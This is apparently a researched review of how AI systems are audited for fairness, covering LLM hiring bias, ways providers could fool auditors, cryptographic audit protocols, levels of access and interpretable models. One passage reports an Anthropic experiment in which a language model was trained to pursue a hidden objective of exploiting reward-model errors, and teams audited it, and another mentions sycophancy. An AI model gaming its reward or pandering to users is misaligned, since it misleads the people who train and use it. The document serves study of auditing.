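Large language models can read a CV and recommend whether to interview the applicant. Researchers have audited them with paired tests and found conflicting results. Karvonen and Marks (2025) describe several earlier studies in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. Two found that adding a simple instruction not to discriminate largely removed race and gender bias. A large study by An and colleagues, which included job descriptions and locations, found small gaps of 1 to 2%. Another, JobFair, found bias against men.

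Karvonen and Marks suspected that the simplest tests were too unlike real hiring. They took 111 real CVs from information technology, varied the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant, and asked each model whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. In the simple version, the gaps between groups were close to zero, as in earlier studies. They then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

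With Meta's details in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points in interview rates. The gap for Mistral Small, a model with publicly available weights, rose from 2 points to 11. Across the main experiments, the differences reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. For race, this is the opposite of what Bertrand and Mullainathan found among human employers. The gaps were about as large without the diversity language from Meta's careers page, which Karvonen and Marks had thought might be responsible.

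The effect was hard to predict. The gap disappeared when the three commercial models had to write out their reasoning before answering, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For the top-10% test, Karvonen and Marks had to use the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. Two careful auditors could therefore test the same model with the same CVs and reach different verdicts because only one asked it to explain its reasoning.

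The models' explanations did not reveal their bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. Removing names would not solve the problem, because the models also favoured applicants whose CVs mentioned a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse.

Karvonen and Marks had more success when they edited the models directly. As a language model processes text, it represents each piece of the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. They collected activations for texts about Black and white people and averaged each set. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gave a direction u along which the model appeared to represent race. They did the same for gender. Then, whenever the model read a CV, they moved its activations to the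 midpoint along each direction. For a single direction, the change is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v is the original list of activations, v·u is its position along the direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. For example, if texts about white people averaged 4 on this scale and texts about Black people averaged 2, the edit would set every text to 3. This would usually alter most of the numbers in the list, but the text's position along any direction at right angles to u would stay the same.

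The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all. It also reduced the bias linked to colleges, although Karvonen and Marks had found the directions using a separate set of artificial texts that signalled race in other ways. This suggests that the models had inferred race from the college rather than simply responding to its prestige. The edit usually reduced general ability only slightly, with scores on a broad knowledge test falling by 0.1 to 1.1 points for three models and by 3.7 for a fourth. But the method requires access to a model's internals, so they could apply it only to models with public weights, and an outsider who found a gap in GPT-4o could not remove it this way.

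These findings are limited because the prompts usually lacked a detailed job description, and the tests compared only Black applicants with white applicants and men with women. An and colleagues found small gaps, which shows that adding context does not always produce a large bias. The commercial models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

More importantly, Karvonen and Marks tested models, while employers use products built on them. A recruitment company gives the model its own instructions, which outsiders usually can't see, so its product may behave quite differently from the same model in a laboratory. The Facebook tests did not have this problem because they measured the advertising system people used.

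### Which systems outsiders can test

The auditors in each case measured a narrow outcome they could count: whether the software labelled a face correctly, who saw an ad, or whether a model recommended an interview. They did not try to establish whether a company's AI was fair in general.

The audits also cost money beyond the price of the queries. Buolamwini and Gebru needed a dermatologist, and Karvonen had a grant and donated computing time. Ali and colleagues and Global Witness had to buy the ads they were studying. The sums were modest, but a rejected applicant or a woman who never saw a vacancy would have had little reason to suspect there was anything to test.

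These audits required only money because the companies let outsiders use their systems. Anyone could place an ad on Facebook or send a photograph to IBM's service. Outsiders don't have that access to a hiring tool sold only to employers or a government's internal system for detecting benefit fraud. They have therefore tended to audit the systems they could use, which are not necessarily the ones that do the most harm.

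## Can an audit be trusted if the company knows it is being tested?

The researchers who tested Facebook's job ads bought them as ordinary customers, so the company had little reason to treat them differently from other customers. Regulators usually have to work more openly. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) notes that current practice requires auditors to notify a platform before an audit. A provider that can recognise the auditor's queries may answer them differently from its customers' queries. It may also pass the audit honestly and change the model afterwards.

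*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 Reuters report on Meta's response when Japanese regulators searched its public ad library for scams. According to the report, Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads it found. The regulators saw a cleaner library, although Meta had not introduced systematic filtering. An audit can also go wrong without any attempt to deceive. During a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook, the algorithm changed without notice.

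### What a passed audit certifies

An auditor with only query access can certify how the system answered certain inputs, and can estimate the gap for the model that produced those answers. Job applicants also need to know that the provider would have given them the same answers it gave the auditor, and that it still uses the same model. A larger sample doesn't help with either, because it only narrows the margin of error in an estimate based on the answers the auditor received.

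Yan and Zhang wanted an audit's result to hold even if the provider later changed the model. They assumed that the provider could change any answer except those to the audited questions, which the auditor could ask again at any time. They call an audit manipulation-proof if every model that gives the same answers to the audited questions has nearly the same gap. The provider could then switch to any of those models, and the auditor's figure would still be roughly correct.

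This can work for simple models. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved that active auditing has no advantage here if the model can produce any combination of answers. All that matters then is how many people the auditor checks in each group, so no strategy for choosing the questions does better than random sampling. The auditor is left with a range of possible gaps, whose width is

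2 − (share of group A audited + share of group B audited)

If the auditor checks 10% of each group, the range of possible later gaps in selection rates has a width of 1.8. Even if the sample showed equal selection rates, the auditor could not rule out a later gap of 90 percentage points in either direction.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, asked how much a provider could change even if the auditor chose the cases as well as possible. They proved that the provider could always widen the gap by at least

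(N − B) ÷ s_max

where B is the number of audited cases and s_max is the size of the larger group. N counts the decisions that would widen the gap if the provider reversed them. These are the rejections in the favoured group and the selections in the other group.

Suppose a tool judges two groups of 5,000 people each and selects half of each group, so the gap in selection rates is zero. The provider could create a gap by reversing the 2,500 rejections in one group and the 2,500 selections in the other, so N is 5,000. If the auditor checks 1,000 cases, the formula gives (5,000 − 1,000) ÷ 5,000 = 0.8, meaning the audit cannot rule out a gap of up to 80 percentage points. If the provider left the model alone, the auditor could use 1,000 randomly chosen cases to measure the gap to within about 6 points.

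The 80-point figure is a worst case. It assumes that the provider has unlimited computing power and no aim except to widen the gap, and that its model can treat every applicant as a separate case. The tool would then select, for example, 90% of one group and 10% of the other. Few employers would want such a tool, even if they could get away with using it.

In experiments, Verma and colleagues looked for the most biased logistic regression models and small neural networks that still matched the audited answers. The changes they found were substantially smaller than the bound. On data about criminal defendants, a logistic regression model could change very little once the auditor had checked more than about 50 cases. Auditing more cases reduced the possible change further but did not eliminate it.

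Godinot and colleagues tried 500 settings of four common types of model on three datasets, auditing 10% of each dataset. On the two larger datasets, which covered criminal defendants and incomes, the settings that predicted new cases best left almost no room for a hidden change. Results were more mixed on the third, which had only 395 students. A provider that just wants an accurate model may therefore choose one that is easy to audit. But on the income and student data, the most flexible settings left room for a hidden change close to the theoretical maximum of 2. In most cases, a provider that wanted to avoid scrutiny could choose the setting that was hardest to audit and lose less than 1% in accuracy.

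### Check questions with known answers

One safeguard is to include some questions whose answers the auditor already knows, which Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues call canaries. The auditor can get these answers by paying people to label the cases or, if the provider has a public service, by querying it beforehand as an ordinary customer. An answer that differs from the known one suggests that the provider altered it for the audit.

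The probability of catching at least one altered answer is

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

Here n is the number of audited cases, m is the number of altered answers, k is the number of check questions, and q is the probability that the provider can't distinguish a check question from the others.

Check questions are much better at exposing a large deception than a small one. For example, an audit of 400 cases might include 20 check questions that the provider can't recognise, so q is 1. If the provider alters 20 answers, each check question has a 5% chance of being among them, and the auditor catches the provider about 64% of the time. If the provider alters only 2, the figure falls to about 10%. When the 400 cases are split equally between two groups, 20 altered answers can hide 10 percentage points of the gap between the groups, and 2 can hide 1 point.

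More check questions help, but even 100 would catch 2 altered answers only about 40% of the time. The check questions also have to look like ordinary cases, because if the provider could recognise half of them, the chance of catching 20 altered answers would fall from 64% to about 40%.

Altered answers are also harder to catch when the groups are unequal in size. If only 40 of the 400 people belonged to the smaller group, 4 altered answers would hide 10 points, and 20 check questions would catch them about 18% of the time. An auditor who samples the groups equally gets better protection without using more queries.

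The known answers must also be reliable. People may disagree about whether an applicant deserves an interview, so a mismatch with a paid labeller's opinion proves little. A mismatch with the provider's public service is stronger evidence, but the provider may have updated the model between the two queries. The auditor would need to query the audited system and the public service at about the same time, or find out when the model last changed.

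### The oblivious audit

A provider can hide a gap with very few altered answers if it knows which cases the auditor will count. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues designed a protocol, R²esPIR, that withholds this information. It has four steps:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large candidate set of cases. Either side can propose cases and ask for additions or deletions, so that the set represents the people the system judges.
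2. The provider runs its model on every case and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a digest, a short code that reveals none of the answers but lets the auditor detect any later change to the table.
3. The auditor picks some of the cases at random and retrieves only those answers, without revealing which cases they are.
4. The auditor calculates the gap, compares it with the tolerance and looks at the answers to any check questions.

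The third step uses a cryptographic method called private information retrieval. In outline, the auditor sends a list of encrypted numbers, with a 1 at the position of the answer it wants and a 0 at every other position. The provider can't read the numbers, but the encryption lets it multiply each one by the corresponding answer and add up the results. The zeros cancel the other answers, leaving an encrypted copy of the one the auditor wants, which only the auditor can decrypt. The auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit of the same size, which matters to a provider with trade secrets.

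Retrieval takes little time and data. In Godinot and colleagues' tests, a request to a table of 128 kibibytes, enough for about a million yes-or-no answers, took about 1 millisecond and 8 kibibytes of data. For a table of 8 gibibytes, it took 3.6 seconds and 2.4 mebibytes. These times don't include preparing the table, and the provider also has to run its model on the whole candidate set. The protocol requires no change to the model.

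Suppose the auditor draws 400 cases from a balanced candidate set of 2,000. To hide 10 points of the gap across the whole set, the provider would have to alter 100 answers, compared with 20 if it knew the audited cases. Either way it alters 5% of the answers, so check questions would be no more likely to catch it. But the provider doesn't know which cases the auditor will draw, and an unlucky draw could show a larger gap than the whole set does. To be fairly sure of passing, it would have to alter more than 5%.

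Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect for a provider that wants to hide half of its gap. They trained models on three public datasets, measured the gaps and put the results into their formulas. The auditor used half of each candidate set. The table shows the calculated probability of detection with 50 check questions.

| Data and groups compared | Ordinary audit | Oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|
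| Criminal defendants, by race | 68% | 90% |
| Criminal defendants, by sex | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card clients, by sex | 20% | 36% |
| Twitter posts, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The protocol helps considerably with the defendants but little with the Twitter posts. The gap for the posts was under 1 point, and the smaller language group made up only 8% of the candidate set, so the provider needed to change very few answers in either type of audit.

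The figures also depend on how certain the provider wants to be of passing. In each case, the calculation assumes the provider removes about the whole gap from the candidate set, although removing half would be enough if the auditor's sample matched that set exactly. A provider that removed only half would be no more likely to be caught by the check questions than in an ordinary audit, but it would fail about half the time because the sample is drawn at random. The protocol therefore makes cheating either easier to detect or less likely to succeed.

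It can't fully prevent cheating, because the provider knows the candidate set and could alter its answers across the whole set. It also doesn't force the provider to give customers the answers in the table. Godinot and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which the provider runs its model on encrypted cases that it can't read, so no shared candidate set is needed. That takes far more computing and often requires changes to the model.

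### Private knowledge of the right answers

An auditor may not know what a model should answer in a given case, but may know a lot about the real outcomes. For example, an auditor of a system that predicts whether people have jobs could collect employment records. A reasonably good model should agree with most of those records. If the answers show no gap between groups but are wrong unusually often, the provider may have altered them to look fair.

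Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that this method works only if the auditor keeps the records secret. A provider that knows what the auditor considers plausible can always find answers that look both fair and plausible. Comparing the answers with a well-known public dataset therefore doesn't guarantee that the auditor will catch a provider determined to cheat.

Keeping the audit secret solves only part of the problem, because models make mistakes even when their providers are honest. In the experiments, these models' answers differed from the auditor's records in roughly 10% to 20% of cases. An auditor has to allow for that many errors or risk accusing honest providers, so some altered answers can go unnoticed.

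Garcia Bourrée and colleagues measured how much unfairness could stay hidden in this way. They used US census data to predict employment and compared white people with everyone else. They also used photographs of celebrities to predict features such as whether a person was smiling, and compared men with women. For each task, they set the permitted error rate to that of the most accurate model they had trained, then increased the audit from 100 cases to 5,000. In three of the four settings, some unfairness remained undetectable even with the largest audits. Hidden unfairness fell to zero only in the test on smiling, an easier task on which models made fewer mistakes, so the auditor could set a stricter limit.

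The method also works badly when the real outcomes are equal across groups. Answers altered to remove a gap may then be closer to the auditor's records than the AI's real answers are. In the mathematical model, the auditor cannot detect the deception if the records show no gap. The auditor can at least calculate the probability of detection beforehand and decide whether the audit is worth doing.

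### Proofs that keep the model secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Here the secret is the model, and the statement might be that its demographic parity gap is below 5 points. The provider starts by making a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The auditor can't read the contents but can tell if the provider changes them.

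*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) describes a system that covers the model's use by customers as well as the initial test. Before launch, the provider commits to the model and a set of test cases, and proves that the fairness gap on those cases is below a public threshold. The provider could choose cases that make the model look fair, which the later stages are meant to catch.

When a customer uses the system, they sign the query electronically and the provider signs the answer. The customer also sends the auditor a hash of the exchange, a short code that reveals nothing about the exchange but would no longer match the provider's record if the provider altered it. After enough customers have used the system, the provider proves that the gap across all their answers is below the threshold. For a random sample from each group, it must also prove that the committed model produced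 each answer and that the provider's record matches the customer's hash.

The auditor learns whether the proofs succeed, how many customers belong to each group and the maximum size of the model, but doesn't see the model's weights or any customer's data.

Franzese and colleagues tested the system on a laptop with five public datasets and logistic regression, a simple type of model. The initial proof took between 10 and 157 seconds, and each customer's exchange took about a quarter of a second. The later audit took about 83 minutes to check 7,600 answers. A provider that cheated by 1 percentage point would have about 5 chances in a billion of escaping that audit, and one that cheated by a quarter of a point would have just under a 1% chance. With only 20 check questions, the audit would miss a 1-point deception about 90% of the time.

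The guarantees hold only if the customers are real and give truthful information, and neither they nor the auditor colludes with the provider. Each record must also contain the customer's protected group, which a lender or employer may not know.

Large models are a further difficulty, because proving that a model produced an answer takes much more computing than producing it. Franzese and colleagues estimated that a proof would take 9.7 seconds per answer for a neural network with 42.5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). But Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, estimated that the same method would take 343,000 seconds, or about four days, for a network of only 62,000 parameters. They also report that the most recent system for large language models needed 15 minutes on graphics processors to prove one answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. At that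 speed, checking 7,600 answers one after another would take 79 days.

Zhang and colleagues' system uses the model's weights and population statistics, such as the difference between the groups' average incomes and how far individuals differ from their group's average, instead of running the model on individual cases. It uses these to calculate a limit on the gap and proves that the calculation is correct. This took 343 seconds for a network with 47 million parameters. The result applies to any population with the same statistics, whereas a proof based on one dataset may not hold for other people.

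The drawback of this saving is that the provider proves only a limit on the gap, not its actual size. If the limit is loose, a fair model could fail to qualify. *Certified but Private* (2026), which describes a competing system for proving how a model behaves around individual inputs, criticises *FairZK* and *OATH* for producing weaker bounds. But the competing system addresses a different question, since an employer could treat each applicant much like similar applicants and still select far more men than women.

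*ZK-SR117* (2026) applies the idea to banks, which would prove to their supervisor that their lending models meet a list of fairness limits. The supervisor would approve the definitions and the data format in advance, but would learn only whether the model met every limit, not by how much it passed or whether it treated a group outside the definitions badly. For measures that require running the model case by case, the design covers only part of the data, to limit the computation.

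### Checking that the model is still the same

The simplest way to check whether a provider has changed its model is to repeat the audit questions. Godinot and colleagues note that this easily reveals a model that answers any of them differently. If the provider releases an update that changes 1 decision in 100, without regard to the audit, the chance that 400 randomly chosen questions all get the same answers as before is less than 2%.

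However, matching answers show only that the model answers those questions the same way, not that the model itself is the same. The theorems of Godinot and colleagues and of Verma and colleagues describe what could have changed elsewhere. If a system doesn't always give the same answer to the same question, as with many language models, the auditor has to repeat each question several times and compare how often each answer appears.

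A better test compares the audited answers with those that customers receive. Check questions do this on a small scale if the auditor obtained the known answers through the public service. In an oblivious audit, the digest also prevents the provider from changing its table after the comparison starts. Neither method checks the audit against every customer's decision.

Zero-knowledge proofs can show that customers are getting the model that was audited. *OATH*, by Franzese and colleagues, randomly checks answers that real customers received, so a provider that used a different model for many of them would almost certainly be caught. Zhang and colleagues describe another possibility, in which each customer checks that the decision came from the model the provider committed to. They developed only the proof of fairness, though, not this check, and a separate proof for every customer would take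 a lot of computation. *OATH* avoids most of that computation by checking a sample afterwards.

An audit finding may no longer apply after the provider changes the model. Such a change is not evidence of dishonesty, since providers also update models to correct mistakes. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues argue that one-off audits are inherently limited because models can change, and that auditors need continuous or adaptive methods.

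### What the provider must agree to

Some of these safeguards work without the provider's help, while others require it to install software or reorganise its records.

| Safeguard | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| Check questions | Answer queries |
| Private knowledge of outcomes | Answer queries |
| Repeated audit questions | Keep answering queries after the audit |
| Oblivious audit | Answer the whole candidate set, commit to the answers and run the retrieval software |
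| Zero-knowledge proofs | Commit to the model, keep signed records and compute the proofs |

Safeguards that need only query access are the easiest to use, but a careful provider has a better chance of defeating them. Cryptographic safeguards give stronger guarantees, but a provider with something to hide has an obvious reason to refuse them. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues therefore assume that a regulator can impose their protocol, provided it requires a reasonable amount of computation. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues observe that zero-knowledge methods are more intrusive and technically restrictive, and that providers have not yet adopted them.

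Without a law that compels cooperation, these methods would mostly certify providers that volunteer. A bank might volunteer to reassure customers, or a software company to win a contract. But a campaign group such as Global Witness can't make Meta commit to a model or answer a candidate set. If a system has no public interface, outsiders may need legal help even to send it a check question.

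## What does an auditor gain by looking inside?

A regulator that can compel a provider to cooperate still has to decide what access to ask for. Query access is the easiest to provide. Inside access, meaning access to a model's weights, code, training data or internal records, takes more work and exposes information companies want to protect.

### Levels of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish five kinds of access.

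| Access | What the auditor can do | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send inputs and read outputs | Sampling audits, paired tests |
| Partial internals | Also see some internal values, such as probabilities | Finding decisions that were nearly different |
| Remote access to internals | Run any analysis on the model without copying its weights | Systematic searches for failures, study of internal concepts, further training |
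| Full weights | Run the same analyses and copy the model | The same, on the auditor's own computers |
| Documents and data | Read training data, code, design records and internal test results | Tracing a problem to its source, choosing better tests |

Seeing some of a tool's internals helps an auditor when the tool outputs only yes or no. The tool might reject one applicant with an estimated 49% chance of success and another with 5%. Both get the same answer, but the probabilities show that the first applicant was nearly accepted.

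An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate gradients, which measure how much a small change to the input would change the output. The auditor can then use gradients to guide a search for inputs that make the system fail, instead of trying changes at random. The auditor can also look for concepts inside the model, as Karvonen and Marks did when they located race and gender in language models. Training the model further can reveal whether it still has an ability that the developer tried to remove.

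Documents and data, such as training records, can show an auditor how the provider built the model, but not how the model treats people.

### Are queries enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone can't support a rigorous audit. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and their guesses shape the findings. Queries also don't show which part of a system produced a result. If a chatbot refuses a racist request, an outsider can't tell whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked its answer. And when an auditor finds a fault, queries provide little guidance for fixing it beyond training the model on the failed examples, which may leave the cause in place.

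They illustrate what inside access adds with sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its users' views. If an auditor who can only query a model suspects that it treats conservatives and liberals differently, the most they can do to rule this out is collect examples in which it doesn't. An auditor with inside access can train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics, and so can't tailor its answers to them. This isn't proof, since a better classifier might succeed. An auditor could use the same test to check whether a model that screens CVs represents applicants' sex.

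Cen and Alur argue that a meaningful audit requires at least query access. They compare it with access to the training data, the training procedure, or the model's design without its weights. None of these establishes how the finished system behaves, because many different models can come from the same data, procedure or design. For example, around 2017 one of the formulas behind Facebook's News Feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". Facebook's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation. An early review of the formula might have made Facebook reconsider it, but an auditor would have needed access to the running system to find out what people saw.

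Cen and Alur list four advantages of queries: they are cheap, keep the provider's methods secret, work on any kind of model, and let the auditor test situations that have not arisen yet, including before launch. Cen and Alur also say the answers are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, but this holds only if the provider answers honestly.

The two papers differ less than this suggests. Cen and Alur accept that queries are sometimes insufficient, and Casper and colleagues accept that they are useful. The disagreement is over how much depth to give up for a test that auditors can apply to many systems. Much of Casper and colleagues' evidence concerns rare or hidden failures, such as prompts that defeat a language model's safeguards. Queries are poor at finding those, which matters less for an audit of selection rates. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what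 access they had, which would help readers tell a clean result based on queries from one based on a full review.

### A hospital tool that predicted the wrong thing

US health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used commercial tool of this kind. Unusually for outside researchers, they had its inputs, its scores and the outcome it was built to predict, as well as patients' medical records.

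The tool did not use race, so a paired test that changed only a patient's race would have found no difference. A comparison of selection rates would have misidentified the disadvantaged group. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those with scores high enough for automatic selection. The tool selected them at about 1.6 times the rate of white patients, so an auditor applying the four-fifths rule would have reported adverse impact on white patients.

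Obermeyer and colleagues instead compared patients with the same score and found that the Black patients were considerably sicker than the white patients, with more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The problem came from the tool's objective, which was to predict how much a patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The tool predicted costs about equally well for both races, so it looked unbiased when judged by its cost predictions.

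To check the explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same kind of data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then confirmed the original finding on its own data from 3.7 million patients. Together, the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

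The researchers needed health records to find the disparity and knowledge of the tool's objective to explain it, but they didn't need the model's weights. An auditor who had the weights but not those records could have studied the model for months without finding the disparity.

### A search for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment that compared levels of access more directly. The researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective.

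The objective concerned reward models, which developers use to score a language model's answers during training. The researchers taught their model about supposed errors in this scoring, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited errors it had been taught about but not trained to exploit. It had learned to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly.

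Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included testing the model's behaviour, searching the training data, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can often interpret.

Four teams make a very small sample. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The data included documents describing the scoring errors, and a real company's records might not contain such a clear clue. Anthropic later gave AI agents the same task.

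### Explanation tools

Explanation tools promise some of this insight without inside access. Two of the best known, LIME and SHAP, can work from a model's answers.

LIME approximates how a black box behaves around one decision. It makes many altered copies of, say, a loan application and submits them to the black box. It then fits a simple formula to the scores, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula might show that, for applications close to this one, each extra £1,000 of income adds about half a point to the score, but it may not hold for other applicants.

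SHAP calculates how much each input contributes to a score. Suppose a lender's model gives 70 points to an applicant who earns £50,000 and has spent five years in the same job, and 40 points to a baseline applicant who earns £30,000 and has spent one year in the job. Raising only the baseline applicant's income to £50,000 takes the score to 60, while raising only the time in the job to five years leaves it at 40. The number of points each input adds therefore depends on which one changes first, so SHAP averages each input's contribution over the possible orders.

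| Order of changes | Income adds | Time in job adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 20 | 10 |
| Time in job first | 30 | 0 |
| Average | 25 | 5 |

The shares, 25 and 5, add up to the 30-point difference between the two applicants. In practice, SHAP usually uses a whole population as its baseline instead of one person. The general rule, which Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, call completeness, is

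sum of the shares = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

where f(x) is the model's output for the applicant. SHAP is also linear, which means that if a model just adds up a separate score for each input, each input's share depends only on its own score.

An applicant might want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the score. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for moderately flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, no complete and linear method can guarantee a better answer than random guessing. They measure how often a method is right when the score rises with income and how often it is right when the score falls, taking the worst case for each. Random guessing makes the two rates add up to 100%, and no test based only on the shares can guarantee a higher total.

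If a model's only input is income, and it gives 40 points at £30,000 and 60 at £50,000, completeness requires income's share to be 20. The share is the same whether the score is rising, flat or falling at £50,000, so an applicant earning that much can't learn from it whether earning £1,000 more would help. Likewise, when a model has several inputs, an auditor can't conclude from a share of zero that it ignores sex or race.

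The theorem describes the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. The theorem doesn't apply to simple linear models or to methods such as LIME that use only inputs similar to the applicant's, although those methods can fail when an auditor asks about a larger change. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest querying the model repeatedly instead. An auditor who wants to know what happens at £51,000 can submit the application with that income and read the score. Explanations can mislead even when nobody intends it, and Casper and colleagues note that a dishonest provider can exploit them to disguise a harmful decision.

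### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use models they can understand from the start. If a stand-in model matched a black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. If it agrees 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10%. Even a stand-in that makes the same predictions may rely on different factors. For example, it might reproduce a model's predictions of re-arrest by using race, when the model uses only age and criminal record, which are correlated with race.

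Rudin's main example is a set of three rules that a program called CORELS derived from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else. On the Florida data they were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The length of the COMPAS questionnaire is also a risk. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

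An auditor can read the three rules in a minute and see that a 19-year-old man with no record gets a worse prediction than a 19-year-old woman with no record. Reading the rules doesn't settle whether a court should accept that difference. A readable model can also have a poorly chosen target. For example, a short formula that predicted healthcare costs could have been as biased as the hospital tool.

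Rudin suggests two possible laws. One would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The other would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version of the ban, in which the organisation must prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate, and predicts that few black boxes would remain in high-stakes use.

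Rudin argues that the usual objection to interpretable models, that they are less accurate, is a myth at least for structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as age or income. Some recent evidence supports this. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, compared several methods on 24 real datasets covering areas such as credit and health. An Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which adds up separate contributions from single inputs and selected pairs of inputs, averaged an AUC of 0.908. LightGBM, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to follow, averaged 0.909.

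But the EBMs contained an average of about 2,300 entries, which few reviewers would read. RuleFit was more compact, with about 133 components, and scored 0.900. Compact models can also be harder to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce sparse models took significantly longer to train. Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more effort, but argues that in high-stakes decisions the harm from a flawed model outweighs that effort.

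Larger comparisons are less favourable to Rudin. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for predictions from tables, rates methods with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The best EBM scored 1,292 and the leading method 1,569, which implies the leader would win about 83% of direct comparisons. Black boxes have since improved. By September 2026, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the top ten were all highly optimised automated systems or tabular foundation models, large models trained in advance to make predictions from new tables. In the November 2026 results in *TabAbax* (2026), the leader scored 1,957 and LightGBM about 1,410, which implies the leader would win about 96% of the time.

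Elo scores show how often one method beats another, not by how much, and an average across many datasets may not apply to a particular decision. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which interpretable models were only modestly less accurate. Recidivism data were among the hardest for every kind of model in Krishnamoorthy's test, so a more complex model may add little there. It therefore makes sense to require, for each use, the comparison that Rudin proposes. The case for interpretable models is weaker for images and free text, where deep learning has large advantages, and an employer who wants software to read CVs has no equally simple substitute.

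### Trade secrets and security

Rudin also blames the business model. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its income if customers were able to use three published rules instead. Some companies argue that secrecy stops people from gaming a system. Rudin replies that a well-designed system should reward real improvement, so that someone who raises their credit score also becomes a better borrower.

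Providers have other reasons for caution. Someone who steals a powerful model's weights could misuse it, and training data may contain personal information. Some laws therefore limit access. Cen and Alur note that California's privacy law does not require businesses to reveal trade secrets in their risk assessments, and that audits under the EU's Digital Services Act must protect confidentiality.

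These are good reasons not to publish everything, but an auditor can examine a secret without publishing it. Casper and colleagues describe three ways to arrange this:

- **Remote access.** The model stays on the provider's servers, and the auditor sends analyses to run on it. The provider could also give the auditor a mock model and mock data for developing tests, then run the finished tests on the real ones.
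- **Secure rooms.** The auditor works at the provider's premises, as nuclear inspectors do. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. A few AI companies have begun to host outside evaluators.
- **Legal duties.** Contracts and professional rules can punish auditors who leak information, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a greater risk, because competitors regularly try to recruit them.

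Remote access is the least developed of these. Some combinations of internal values would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so the provider needs a way to object to particular requests, and someone has to decide whether each objection is genuine. Secure rooms give the auditor more freedom but require travel and skilled staff. A regulator responsible for thousands of hiring tools could not afford that for each one.

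Companies also have an interest in presenting queries as sufficient for an audit. While lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act in 2021, Google claimed there would always be better ways to check a system than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated and expect developers to keep limiting outside auditors' access unless the law requires more.

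## Can AI models do the auditing?

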